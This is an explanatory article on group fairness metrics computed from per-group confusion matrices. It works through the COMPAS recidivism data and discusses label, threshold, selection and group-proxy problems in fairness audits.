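# Group Fairness Measures Built from Confusion-Matrix Counts in Binary Classification

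## Classifiers, groups and the four counts

Group fairness measures are statistics for checking whether a decision system treats different groups of people alike. Most start from the confusion matrix, a small table of counts that compares a system's predictions about people with what actually happened. An analyst fills in one table for each group, say one for women and one for men, divides some of the counts by others, and compares the results. IBM's Fairness 360 toolkit alone held more than 70 fairness metrics in 2022, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023). But the same few counts are enough to compute most group measures, apart from those that rest on causal models. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) still lists rates from the confusion matrix as the usual metrics.

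Individual fairness, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires similar treatment for any two people who are similar for the purpose of a task. Checking this takes an agreed measure of similarity, which no table of counts contains. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict many technical papers assume between the two ideals comes from applying the measures bluntly, not from the principles behind them.

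### From a score to a yes or no

A classifier is a rule that takes the available facts about a case and predicts something uncertain. A binary classifier gives one of two answers to a question such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a transaction is fraudulent. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, allows the outcome to lie in the past, as with fraud, as long as the person deciding is unsure of it. In the usual notation, X stands for the facts, Y for the actual outcome and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the prediction. Y and Ŷ each take the value 1 or 0.

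The value 1 marks the positive class, which is the outcome the designers set the classifier to detect, whether it is good or bad for the person classified. The examples in Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) are mostly welcome outcomes, such as a promotion or a place at college. A lender looking for likely defaulters will often make default the positive class. A false positive is then a good customer turned away, whereas under the opposite coding it would be a loan to somebody who fails to repay. *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion, and readers have to check the coding in each paper.

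Classifiers often work in two steps. They first compute a risk score, a number meant to rise with the chance of a positive outcome, and then apply a threshold, predicting 1 if the score is above it and 0 otherwise. For example, a clinic might calculate each person's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and label everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. This would be a crude classifier, but much more elaborate ones can use the same two steps.

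The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes the people in charge would rather avoid. Suppose the score is the probability that Y = 1 given everything in X. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the threshold should be one half, which gives the fewest errors that any rule using X could achieve. If false alarms are worse, the threshold should be higher.

The standard example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 were labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and published its analysis in May 2016. ProPublica's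 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats medium and high scores as positive, meaning a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide describes them as the scores that interest supervision agencies. The threshold is therefore between 4 and 5.

(The first version of that page, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), gave the low band as 1 to 3. The later version has 1 to 4, and the data bear it out: exactly as many people have scores of 1 to 4 as carry the label "low", namely 3,897.)

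### The sensitive attribute

Checking a classifier for fairness requires one more variable than checking its accuracy. This variable is the sensitive attribute, A, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion that has been a basis for unjustified treatment in the past. People with the same value of A form a sensitive group, and each person belongs to exactly one group. To consider several characteristics at once, an analyst can combine them into a single attribute with values such as "black woman" and "white man".

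The classifier need not take A as an input; the analyst uses A afterwards to group the results. Removing A from the inputs does not ensure that the classifier ignores it, because a large set of seemingly unrelated features usually encodes A. *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories, where many weak clues together reveal a person's gender.

The choice of A limits what an analysis can find. ProPublica used race classifications from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified defendants as black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Comparing black and white defendants does not show, for example, how the score performs for women compared with men.

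### Four counts for each group

Once the outcomes have come in, every person falls into one of four cells:

- A true positive (TP) has a positive prediction and a positive outcome. In the COMPAS data this is a defendant with a medium or high score whom the police arrested again within two years.
- A false positive (FP) has a positive prediction and a negative outcome: a medium or high score, and no new arrest.
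- A false negative (FN) has a negative prediction and a positive outcome: a low score followed by a new arrest.
- A true negative (TN) has a low score and no new arrest.

The counts for a group are sums over its members. For each person i in group a, let yᵢ be the actual outcome and ŷᵢ the prediction. Then, adding up over everyone in the group,

TPₐ = Σ yᵢ ŷᵢ

FPₐ = Σ (1 − yᵢ) ŷᵢ

FNₐ = Σ yᵢ (1 − ŷᵢ)

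TNₐ = Σ (1 − yᵢ)(1 − ŷᵢ)

For each person, exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the other three equal 0, so everyone is counted once. The four counts for a group form its confusion matrix. Here are the two matrices that ProPublica published for black and white defendants, with totals added.

| Group | Actual outcome | Medium or high score (predicted positive) | Low score (predicted negative) | Total |
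|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | New arrest | TP 1,369 | FN 532 | 1,901 |
| Black | No new arrest | FP 805 | TN 990 | 1,795 |
| Black | Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 3,696 |
| White | New arrest | TP 505 | FN 461 | 966 |
| White | No new arrest | FP 349 | TN 1,139 | 1,488 |
| White | Total | 854 | 1,600 | 2,454 |

The arithmetic behind these eight numbers is sound. Downey (2018) rebuilt the tables in a public notebook from ProPublica's raw file of 7,214 defendants, and every cell matched exactly. Whether arrest is the right proxy for reoffending, and whether the file includes the right people, are much more open to dispute.

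Authors lay out confusion matrices differently, so it helps to read the headings before the numbers. ProPublica's original table has the low scores in the left-hand column and the people with no new arrest in the top row, which is labelled "Survived", a term from the statistics of survival times. The true negatives are therefore in the top left corner, where many textbooks put the true positives. The right-hand column is headed "High" but also includes the medium scores.

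### Totals and the base rate

In the layout above, the row totals of each group's matrix are the actual positives (TP + FN) and the actual negatives (FP + TN). The column totals are the predicted positives (TP + FP) and the predicted negatives (FN + TN). The four cells add up to the group's size, n.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are actually positive, (TP + FN)/n. It is 1,901/3,696, or 51.4%, among black defendants and 966/2,454, or 39.4%, among white defendants. Strictly speaking, these are rates of new arrest within two years. Much of the later argument about COMPAS stems from this 12-point difference.

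Predictions play no part in the base rate, because changing them moves people between columns and never between rows. A different threshold shows this. Downey's notebook also splits all 7,214 defendants by the three score labels, which makes it possible to recount with only "high" scores as positive predictions:

| All defendants | TP | FP | FN | TN | Actual positives | Actual negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
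| Medium or high counts as positive | 2,035 | 1,282 | 1,216 | 2,681 | 3,251 | 3,963 |
| Only high counts as positive | 1,001 | 402 | 2,250 | 3,561 | 3,251 | 3,963 |

All four counts change a great deal. False positives fall by more than two thirds, and false negatives nearly double. The totals of actual positives and negatives stay the same.

*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) builds on this regularity. It treats the size of each group and its number of actual positives as known constants. For a fixed set of people and outcomes, these don't depend on the classifier, so only two counts per group are free to vary. Of the 3,696 black defendants, 1,901 had a new arrest, so 1,369 true positives imply 532 false negatives, and 805 false positives imply 990 true negatives.

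### Adding the groups together

The confusion matrix for a whole population is the cell-by-cell sum of the group matrices. With k groups there are 4k counts, four from each group. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, describe the data for two groups as a list of eight values. Kim and colleagues stack the group matrices and call the result the fairness–confusion tensor.

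The Broward County file contains 6,150 black and white defendants, 1,064 short of the total. The rest are 637 Hispanic, 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants, and 377 listed as "other". A full account by race would thus take six matrices and 24 counts. Splitting each group by sex would double that to 48 counts, and some groups would be tiny, such as the two Asian women in the file.

The group matrices add up to the pooled table, but they cannot be recovered from it. The table for all defendants has 1,282 false positives, and only the group matrices show that 805 of these people were black, 349 white and 128 from the remaining groups. The reason for counting each group separately is that a system can look unremarkable in the pooled table while its mistakes fall mostly on one group.

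Raw counts are a poor basis for comparing groups. The file contains more black than white defendants, so even an even-handed tool could easily produce more false positives among black defendants. A fair comparison needs rates, and the counts can be divided by more than one sensible total.

### What an auditor needs

To fill in these tables, an auditor needs only each person's prediction, outcome and group, not the model's formula, inputs or training data. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious", and point out that in many cases no other analysis is possible, because the formula and training data are not public. They also see a merit in such measures, because going further, in their view, means making subjective judgements or causal assumptions about particular inputs.

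COMPAS fits that description. ProPublica reported that Northpointe, which disputed the analysis, did not publicly disclose how it calculated the scores. The company gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The reporters did their analysis without those calculations. They obtained the scores through a public records request and the criminal records from the county clerk's website, then matched the two by name and date of birth. ProPublica credits a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had already used the same kind of table to check a different risk score on 532 men in a work-release programme.

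The Broward County scores are now more than a decade old, and the case is best read as history, but new tools of the same kind are still appearing. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan's prison service scheduled a pilot for 1 December 2026 of a classification system meant to improve its predictions of violence by prisoners.

A more recent audit had even less cooperation. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to choose which parents claiming an allowance for looking after sick children to investigate, and it refused to release the model's code or input variables. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how the journalists instead got an old dataset from the agency's supervisory body. The dataset contained the investigation results for 6,129 people investigated in 2017, along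 with characteristics such as sex, income and foreign background. The reporters used it to test the model against six definitions of fairness and found marked differences between groups on all of them. Sweden's data protection authority then opened an inspection. The agency took the system out of use during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

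The audit was possible because the Swedish data on 6,129 people included 1,047 whom the agency had drawn at random, in addition to the 5,082 whom the model had selected. Welfare agencies do not normally investigate claimants whom a model does not select, so nobody learns whether those claims contained mistakes. Without those outcomes, an auditor can count true and false positives but cannot tell true negatives from false ones.

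## What decides how a person is counted

Deciding each person's prediction, outcome and group takes a good deal of judgement, though filling in the confusion matrix afterwards takes none. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out that these choices can have large social consequences, yet mathematical definitions of fairness generally leave them outside the evaluation. Each choice puts particular people in particular cells, and an auditor who knows which cells can often work out how much a result depends on the choice.

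### The positive class

Swapping the labels of the two outcomes changes nobody's treatment, but it renames all four cells. True positives trade places with true negatives, and false positives with false negatives. Take a lender with two groups of 100 applicants, and suppose for the moment that somebody knows who would have repaid:

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
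|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Equal true positive rates require that the same share of actual positives in each group get a positive prediction. If repayment is the positive class, the rate is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, which is 60 of 80 in group A and 30 of 40 in group B, or 75% in both. If default is the positive class, the rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender turns away, which is 15 of 20 (75%) in group A but 30 of 60 (50%) in group B. The same 200 decisions therefore meet the requirement only when repayment is the positive class.

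Researchers may code either the desirable or the undesirable outcome as 1. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) codes the ability to repay as 1, so equal true positive rates protect borrowers who can repay. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) codes a new arrest as 1, so equal true positive rates apply to defendants who are arrested again. Under that coding, protecting defendants who are not arrested again requires equal false positive rates.

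An auditor can easily remedy this by stating the coding and publishing all four counts for each group, so that readers can relabel the cells themselves. Readers still have to decide whom the comparison ought to protect. Everyone in a cell also counts equally, although Mitchell and colleagues note that being refused a loan for education will probably change a person's life more than being refused one for a holiday home.

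### The threshold

Imagine ten people with risk scores from 1 to 10, one person at each score. Those with scores of 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10 turn out positive. Here are the counts at two cut-offs:

| Predicted positive if the score is | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 or more | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Only the three people with scores between the cut-offs are now counted differently. The person with a score of 6 was a true positive and is now a false negative, while those with 5 and 7 were false positives and are now true negatives. Raising a threshold can make only these two kinds of change, and lowering it reverses them. If many members of one group but few of another have scores between the cut-offs, changing the threshold can open or close a gap between the groups even though no score changes.

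An auditor who has the scores can redo the counts at every cut-off, and a ten-point scale has only nine possible cut-offs. Barenstein (2019) did this for the Broward County scores in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and plotted how the two kinds of error trade off as the cut-off moves.

It is harder to say which cut-off affected the people in the file. ProPublica chose its cut-off with supervision agencies in mind, but the file covers people awaiting trial, and judges are free to ignore the scores. Barenstein finds it unclear how much judges relied on the scores when setting bail, though he cites work by Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between score bands.

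### The recorded outcome

The outcome in the data is often a stand-in for the one people care about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who was arrested for one. Suppose a tool performs identically in two groups of 100 people, and half of each group reoffends. The police arrest every reoffender in group A but miss one in five in group B, regardless of what the tool predicted.

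| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, and group B in truth | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B as recorded | 32 | 18 | 8 | 42 |

Eight of group B's true positives are now counted as false positives, and two of its false negatives are counted as true negatives. The false positive rate (the share of actual negatives predicted positive) appears to be 18 out of 60, or 30%, but the true rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. So the tool seems to raise more false alarms about the group whose crimes the police overlook. The false negative rate (the share of actual positives predicted negative) stays at 20%, but only because the police missed flagged and unflagged people equally often.

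In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) call people who reoffend but are not arrested "hidden recidivists" and calculate how they could affect the COMPAS figures. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records for black defendants are complete. Under these assumptions, white and black defendants would have the same true reoffending rate if 12% of all white defendants were hidden recidivists. That is about 294 people, from among the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest.

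The answer depends on the scores of those 294 people. If all of them had medium or high scores, the false positives among white defendants would fall from 349 to 55, and the false positive rate from 23% to about 5%. If all of them had low scores, the 349 false positives would remain but there would be only 1,194 actual negatives, so the rate would rise to 29%, still well below the 45% for black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that in most of the cases in between, the true disparities would be larger than the observed ones.

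Which group's crimes go unrecorded more often may depend on the offence. For drug offences, the same paper cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, while black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For assault and robbery, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found arrest rates generally higher for white offenders, with large differences between places and types of offence. A file that mixes offences may therefore contain errors in both directions.

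ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had been matched to the wrong criminal record, usually because of a mistyped name or date of birth. Barenstein could not tell whether the data included offenses that defendants committed elsewhere after leaving Florida.

An auditor can instead ask how many hidden outcomes it would take to overturn the finding. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built software for this that requires only predictions, outcomes and groups. It reproduced the COMPAS bounds, and it gave tighter ones when the user assumed that, among people who reoffend, the chance of being recorded does not depend on their other characteristics. Under that assumption, an auditor can recover the false negative rate exactly, as in the invented example above. But the auditor cannot confirm the assumption from the data, and Fawkes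 and colleagues warn that an unrealistic one gives a false sense of security.

### Who is in the file

ProPublica meant to analyze only people it could follow for two years. Its criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so its data should have included nobody screened after 1 April 2014. Barenstein plotted the defendants by screening date and found 998 people screened after that cut-off, all of them recidivists. ProPublica had kept anyone who was observed for two years or who reoffended within two years, so people screened after the cut-off were included only if they had reoffended.

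Removing the 998 people reduces only two cells, the true positives and the false negatives. The table gives the results by race, with percentages calculated from Barenstein's counts. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative predictions that are correct.

| Defendants | TP | FN | Base rate | PPV | NPV | FPR | FNR |
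|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, original file | 1,369 | 532 | 51.4% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 28.0% |
| Black, corrected | 969 | 375 | 42.8% | 54.6% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 27.9% |
| White, original file | 505 | 461 | 39.4% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 23.5% | 47.7% |
| White, corrected | 330 | 314 | 30.2% | 48.6% | 78.4% | 23.5% | 48.8% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it uses only people who did not reoffend, and the correction affects none of them. The false negative rate could have changed a lot, but it hardly did because the surplus recidivists happened to have scores similar to those of the recidivists who belonged in the file. Scores were medium or high for 62% of the surplus recidivists and 63% of the others.

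ProPublica's main finding, the difference in error rates, therefore still holds. The predictive values, on which Northpointe based its defence, do change, and the PPV gap between black and white defendants grows from about 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used the same file for its rebuttal and missed the mistake, as had several academic teams.

Barenstein's check, which is easy to repeat, plots the number of people by date of entry separately for each outcome and compares the two patterns. Another cut-off is also worth trying. Barenstein tried 15 January 2014, to allow for time in prison, and the overall base rate was 36.3% instead of 36.2%. He did not address other oddities, including 756 people whom ProPublica had dropped for no reason he could find.

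Checking a dataset cannot account for people who never had a chance to be in it. Defendants enter the data because a police officer arrested them, and borrowers because they applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm whose reputation deters women from applying. The firm may appear to treat the women who do apply fairly. Whether to judge it against its own applicants or against everyone looking for similar work depends on the purpose of the audit, and they see no general answer.

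### Missing outcomes

Sometimes a dataset includes the right people but lacks their outcomes. For example, a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcomes are observed.

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants, of whom 50 repay and 10 default. With repayment as the positive class, there are 50 true positives and 10 false positives. The 40 refused applicants are false negatives and true negatives in unknown proportions. If a court jails everyone whom a tool flags as dangerous, the true and false positives can't be told apart, because only the released defendants have outcomes. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture calls this "designedly missing data".

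Some measures are useless when calculated only from people with known outcomes. There are no false negatives among approved borrowers, so the true positive rate is 50 out of 50. It will be 100% in every group, however badly the lender treats one of them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove in general that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero.

Older records don't solve the problem either, because they also depend on someone's decisions about whom to release. The Carnegie Mellon lecture describes hypothetical courts that released only the few gang members who could prove they had turned their lives around. In the resulting data, gang membership might well predict a lower risk of reoffending.

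The most cautious approach is to calculate the rate at both extremes. If all 40 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender's true positive rate is 50/90, or 56%. If none would have, it is 100%. The actual rate must be in this range, but a range that wide will seldom show whether two groups differ.

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. Say that 10 of the 40 would really have repaid, and a model puts the number at 20. The true rate is 50/60, or 83%, and the auditor will report 50/70, or 71%. In general, Valdrighi and colleagues show, the true rate for each group is multiplied by

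κ = 1 − rε/φ

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refuses (0.4 in the example), ε is the model's average overestimate among those refused (0.25), and φ is the share of the whole group counted as able to repay after the prediction (0.7). If κ differs between groups, the reported gap is wrong. A lender that tuned its system to shrink the reported gap could succeed just by exploiting the model's mistakes.

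Narrower answers usually depend on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from those without. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to estimate the trade-off between accuracy and fairness under this assumption. The method works only if some people of every kind were accepted. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants to compare them with. The paper also shows that, for one pair of measures, it is sometimes possible without the assumption to construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be.

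Some courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. In those courts, the behavior of defendants released by the most lenient judges helps to show how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used this method to study an algorithm's bail recommendations in New York City. Among defendants with identical potential for misconduct before trial, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for black defendants.

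An institution can also create the randomness itself, as Sweden's benefits agency did when it randomly selected some claimants for investigation. A bank could approve a few applications that it would normally refuse and accept the losses, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants to get more accurate counts.

Missing and misrecorded outcomes often occur together. Fawkes and colleagues judged that, of 14 datasets researchers commonly use to test fairness methods, 85% had a selection problem and 69% used a proxy outcome. In one experiment on US census data, they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Under those assumptions, the data were consistent with the largest possible gap between groups, even for a classifier trained to have equal error rates. Ruling out this worst case takes knowledge from outside the dataset.

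### Group labels

If a person's group is recorded incorrectly, that person is counted in the same cell of another group's matrix. For example, a false positive in group A becomes a false positive in group B. The pooled table does not change, so the mistake cannot be detected from it.

Auditors often have no group labels. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages. Asking people to volunteer the information doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who answer may differ from those who don't, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes in the case of sexual orientation. Auditors therefore estimate people's groups. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a person's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their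 neighbourhood to give a probability for each group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans.

Wrong group labels mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured differences between them. Suppose the true false positive rates are 40% in group A and 20% in group B. If a fifth of the actual negatives labelled A really belong to B, the measured rate for A is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%. If a tenth of those labelled B really belong to A, the measured rate for B is 22%, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives the same kind of mixing for regression analyses and shows that it can occur even when the labels are right for most people.

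That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group, but often they are not. BISG is more likely to mistake a black person for white if that person lives in a mostly white area. If such people are also better off, and the classifier flags them less often, then counting them as white raises the measured flag rate for black people and can widen the gap. Among the earlier studies reviewed by Xin and colleagues, two on mortgages found that BISG exaggerated racial disparities, and later work on loans found cases where proxies understated them.

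Using the probabilities directly improves on assigning each person to their most likely group. Someone with a 0.7 probability of belonging to A then adds 0.7 to a cell in A's matrix and a total of 0.3 to the same cell in the other groups' matrices. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG, reports that summing the new method's probabilities estimates each group's size more accurately than counting each person in their most likely group.

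Weighted counts can still be wrong. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) show in *De-Biasing the Bias* that the error in a rate depends only on how wrong the probabilities are in the cells that make up that rate. For the false negative rate, those cells are the false negatives and the true positives. The auditor can try a range of plausible errors in these two cells and report the resulting range of rates.

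Wastvedt and colleagues did this for a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. With errors as small as those of the best available proxy, the false positive rates barely changed. When they assumed errors of 20%, linked as closely as possible to the model's own mistakes, the ranges for all four racial groups overlapped. They also derived a simple upper limit on the error, but it is too loose to be useful in practice for predictive values.

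BISG is least accurate for some of the smallest groups. A common measure of its accuracy is the chance that it gives a member of a group a higher probability of belonging to that group than it gives an outsider, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wastvedt and colleagues quote figures of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest racial and ethnic groups in the United States, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An audit may therefore reveal little about such groups, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a model can look acceptable on every attribute a report covers while harming a subgroup. The osteoporosis study began with six groups but had to drop two because the researchers could not find reliable figures for how common the disease is among them.

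## Turning counts into rates

COMPAS gave low scores to 532 black defendants and 461 white defendants who went on to have a new arrest. These misses made up 28.0% of the 1,901 black defendants with a new arrest and 47.7% of the 966 white defendants with one. Comparing only the raw counts would wrongly suggest that COMPAS was more likely to miss black reoffenders.

Even when two groups are the same size, their false positive counts can differ just because their base rates differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and a tool wrongly flags one in five actual negatives in both. With a base rate of 20%, the first group has 800 actual negatives and 160 false positives. With a base rate of 60%, the second has 400 actual negatives and 80 false positives. The first group has twice as many false positives only because it has twice as many actual negatives.

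### One numerator, several denominators

The COMPAS file has 805 false positives among black defendants and 349 among white defendants. There are at least three sensible totals to divide them by:

| False positives divided by | Black | White | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 21.8% | 14.2% | How common are wrongly flagged people in this group? |
| Actual negatives | 44.8% | 23.5% | How often did the tool flag someone who had no new arrest? |
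| Predicted positives | 37.0% | 40.9% | How often was a flag wrong? |

All three pairs of figures are correct. Black defendants fare worse on the first two questions, and white defendants fare slightly worse on the last. ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same counts of people by different totals. ProPublica based its accusation on the 44.8% and 23.5%, and Northpointe based its defence on how close the 37.0% and 40.9% are.

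Probability notation makes the denominator explicit. The false positive rate for group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), where the vertical bar means "given that". The conditions to the right of the bar define the denominator, here the members of group a who are actually negative. Strictly, 805/1,795 describes only the people in the file. It is a frequentist estimate when used to estimate a probability for people outside the file, such as next year's defendants.

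Here are all the usual rates for both groups, calculated from ProPublica's counts. "Flagged" from here on means having a medium or high score.

| Denominator | Rate | Formula | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | True positive rate (TPR) | TP/(TP + FN) | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Actual positives | False negative rate (FNR) | FN/(TP + FN) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Actual negatives | False positive rate (FPR) | FP/(FP + TN) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
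| Actual negatives | True negative rate (TNR) | TN/(FP + TN) | 55.2% | 76.5% |
| Predicted positives | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP/(TP + FP) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Predicted positives | False discovery rate (FDR) | FP/(TP + FP) | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Predicted negatives | Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN/(TN + FN) | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| Predicted negatives | False omission rate (FOR) | FN/(TN + FN) | 35.0% | 28.8% |
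| Whole group | Selection rate | (TP + FP)/n | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Whole group | Accuracy | (TP + TN)/n | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| Whole group | Base rate | (TP + FN)/n | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Not a share | False positives per false negative | FP/FN | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Not a share | Predicted per actual positive | (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) | 1.14 | 0.88 |

### Dividing by the actual class

Each of the first four rates is the share of cases with a given actual outcome that received a given prediction. TPR and FNR have the same denominator and add up to 100%, as do FPR and TNR, so one rate from each pair determines the other. In medicine and machine learning, TPR is also called "sensitivity" or "recall", and TNR is also called "specificity".

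Mitchell and colleagues associate these rates with the people whom the model evaluates. A defendant who would never have reoffended wants to know how likely the tool was to flag someone like that, which is the FPR. In Broward County, the TPR and FPR are both about 20 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, so the tool flagged black defendants more often whether or not they had a new arrest.

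Nobody can look up these rates for a person at the time of the decision, because the denominator depends on future outcomes. It also depends on who is included in the data. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a warning from Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the police could lower a false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then classifies as low risk. In the COMPAS data, adding 1,637 black defendants with low scores and no new arrest would lower the black FPR to the white rate of 23.5% without helping the 805 black defendants whom the tool wrongly flagged.

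### Dividing by the predicted class

A judge who reads a score knows the prediction but not the outcome. Among flagged people, PPV (also called precision) is the share whose outcome is positive, and FDR is the share whose outcome is negative, so the two sum to 1. Among people with negative predictions, NPV is the share whose outcome is negative, and FOR is the rest. PPV and NPV have no fixed sum because they describe different people.

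*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls FDR and FOR "conditional use error" because officials in the field act on the predicted outcome. It calls FPR and FNR "conditional procedure error". Northpointe favored the first pair, which reflects a judge's perspective. According to ProPublica, the company said the figures on inaccurate predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

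The predictive values also differ between the two races. Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants, whether flagged or not. The difference between the sexes is larger. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. An official who assumes that a high score means the same risk for both sexes will overestimate how likely high-scoring women are to reoffend.

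In most layouts, rates based on actual class are calculated within the rows of the confusion matrix, and predictive values within the columns. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) labels each fairness definition "H" or "V", for horizontal or vertical. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses the same rule and warns against confusing the two kinds of rate. The rule fails when the table is arranged differently. Mitchell and colleagues put the decisions in the rows, so applying the rule to their table would produce a predictive value instead of an error rate.

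### Dividing by the whole group

The selection rate is the only rate in the table that doesn't use outcomes. An auditor can calculate it for the lender in the previous section, who never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. But because it leaves out outcomes, it can't show whether any of the decisions were correct. The base rate uses outcomes but not predictions.

Accuracy uses all four cells, but it blends two quite different rates:

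accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

Accuracy is 0.514 × 72.0% + 0.486 × 55.2%, or 63.8%, for black defendants and 0.394 × 52.3% + 0.606 × 76.5%, or 67.0%, for white defendants. The true positive rate is about 20 points higher for black defendants, and the true negative rate is about 20 points higher for white defendants, so the differences mostly cancel out. Barenstein notes that Northpointe criticised ProPublica for leaving accuracy out of its comparison by race. ProPublica did leave it out, but groups with nearly equal accuracy can still have very different error rates. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* adds that comparing overall accuracy treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable, which in many settings they are not.

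The base rate also affects how much a given accuracy improves on giving everyone in a group the same label. Labelling every white defendant low risk would be right 60.6% of the time, and COMPAS improves on that by about 6 points. For black defendants, the best single label is "high risk", which would be right 51.4% of the time, and COMPAS improves on that by about 12 points. So COMPAS is more accurate for white defendants, but its improvement over a single label is larger for black defendants.

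### Two quotients that are not shares

The last two figures in the table compare one count with another that does not contain it. They can therefore exceed 1.

FP/FN is the ratio of false positives to false negatives. It was 1.51 for black defendants, or about three false positives for every two false negatives, and about three for every four for white defendants. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* calls this the cost ratio and treats it as a policy choice. If a tool makes two false negatives for each false positive, its users are in effect treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative. Some authors divide false negatives by false positives instead, which changes 1.51 to 0.66.

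The ratio FP/FN needs careful interpretation when groups have different base rates. If two groups have the same FPR and FNR, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of members who can become false negatives and a smaller share who can become false positives. Its FP/FN will therefore be lower, even if nobody decided to weigh the errors differently.

The ratio (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) is the number of people flagged divided by the number who turned out positive, which equals the selection rate divided by the base rate. ProPublica used this comparison in its reply to Northpointe. The tool put 59% of black defendants in the higher-risk category, while 51% of all black defendants had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. ProPublica concluded that the more likely error was a false positive for black defendants and a false negative for white defendants. The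 inference is valid because TP appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when FP is greater than FN.

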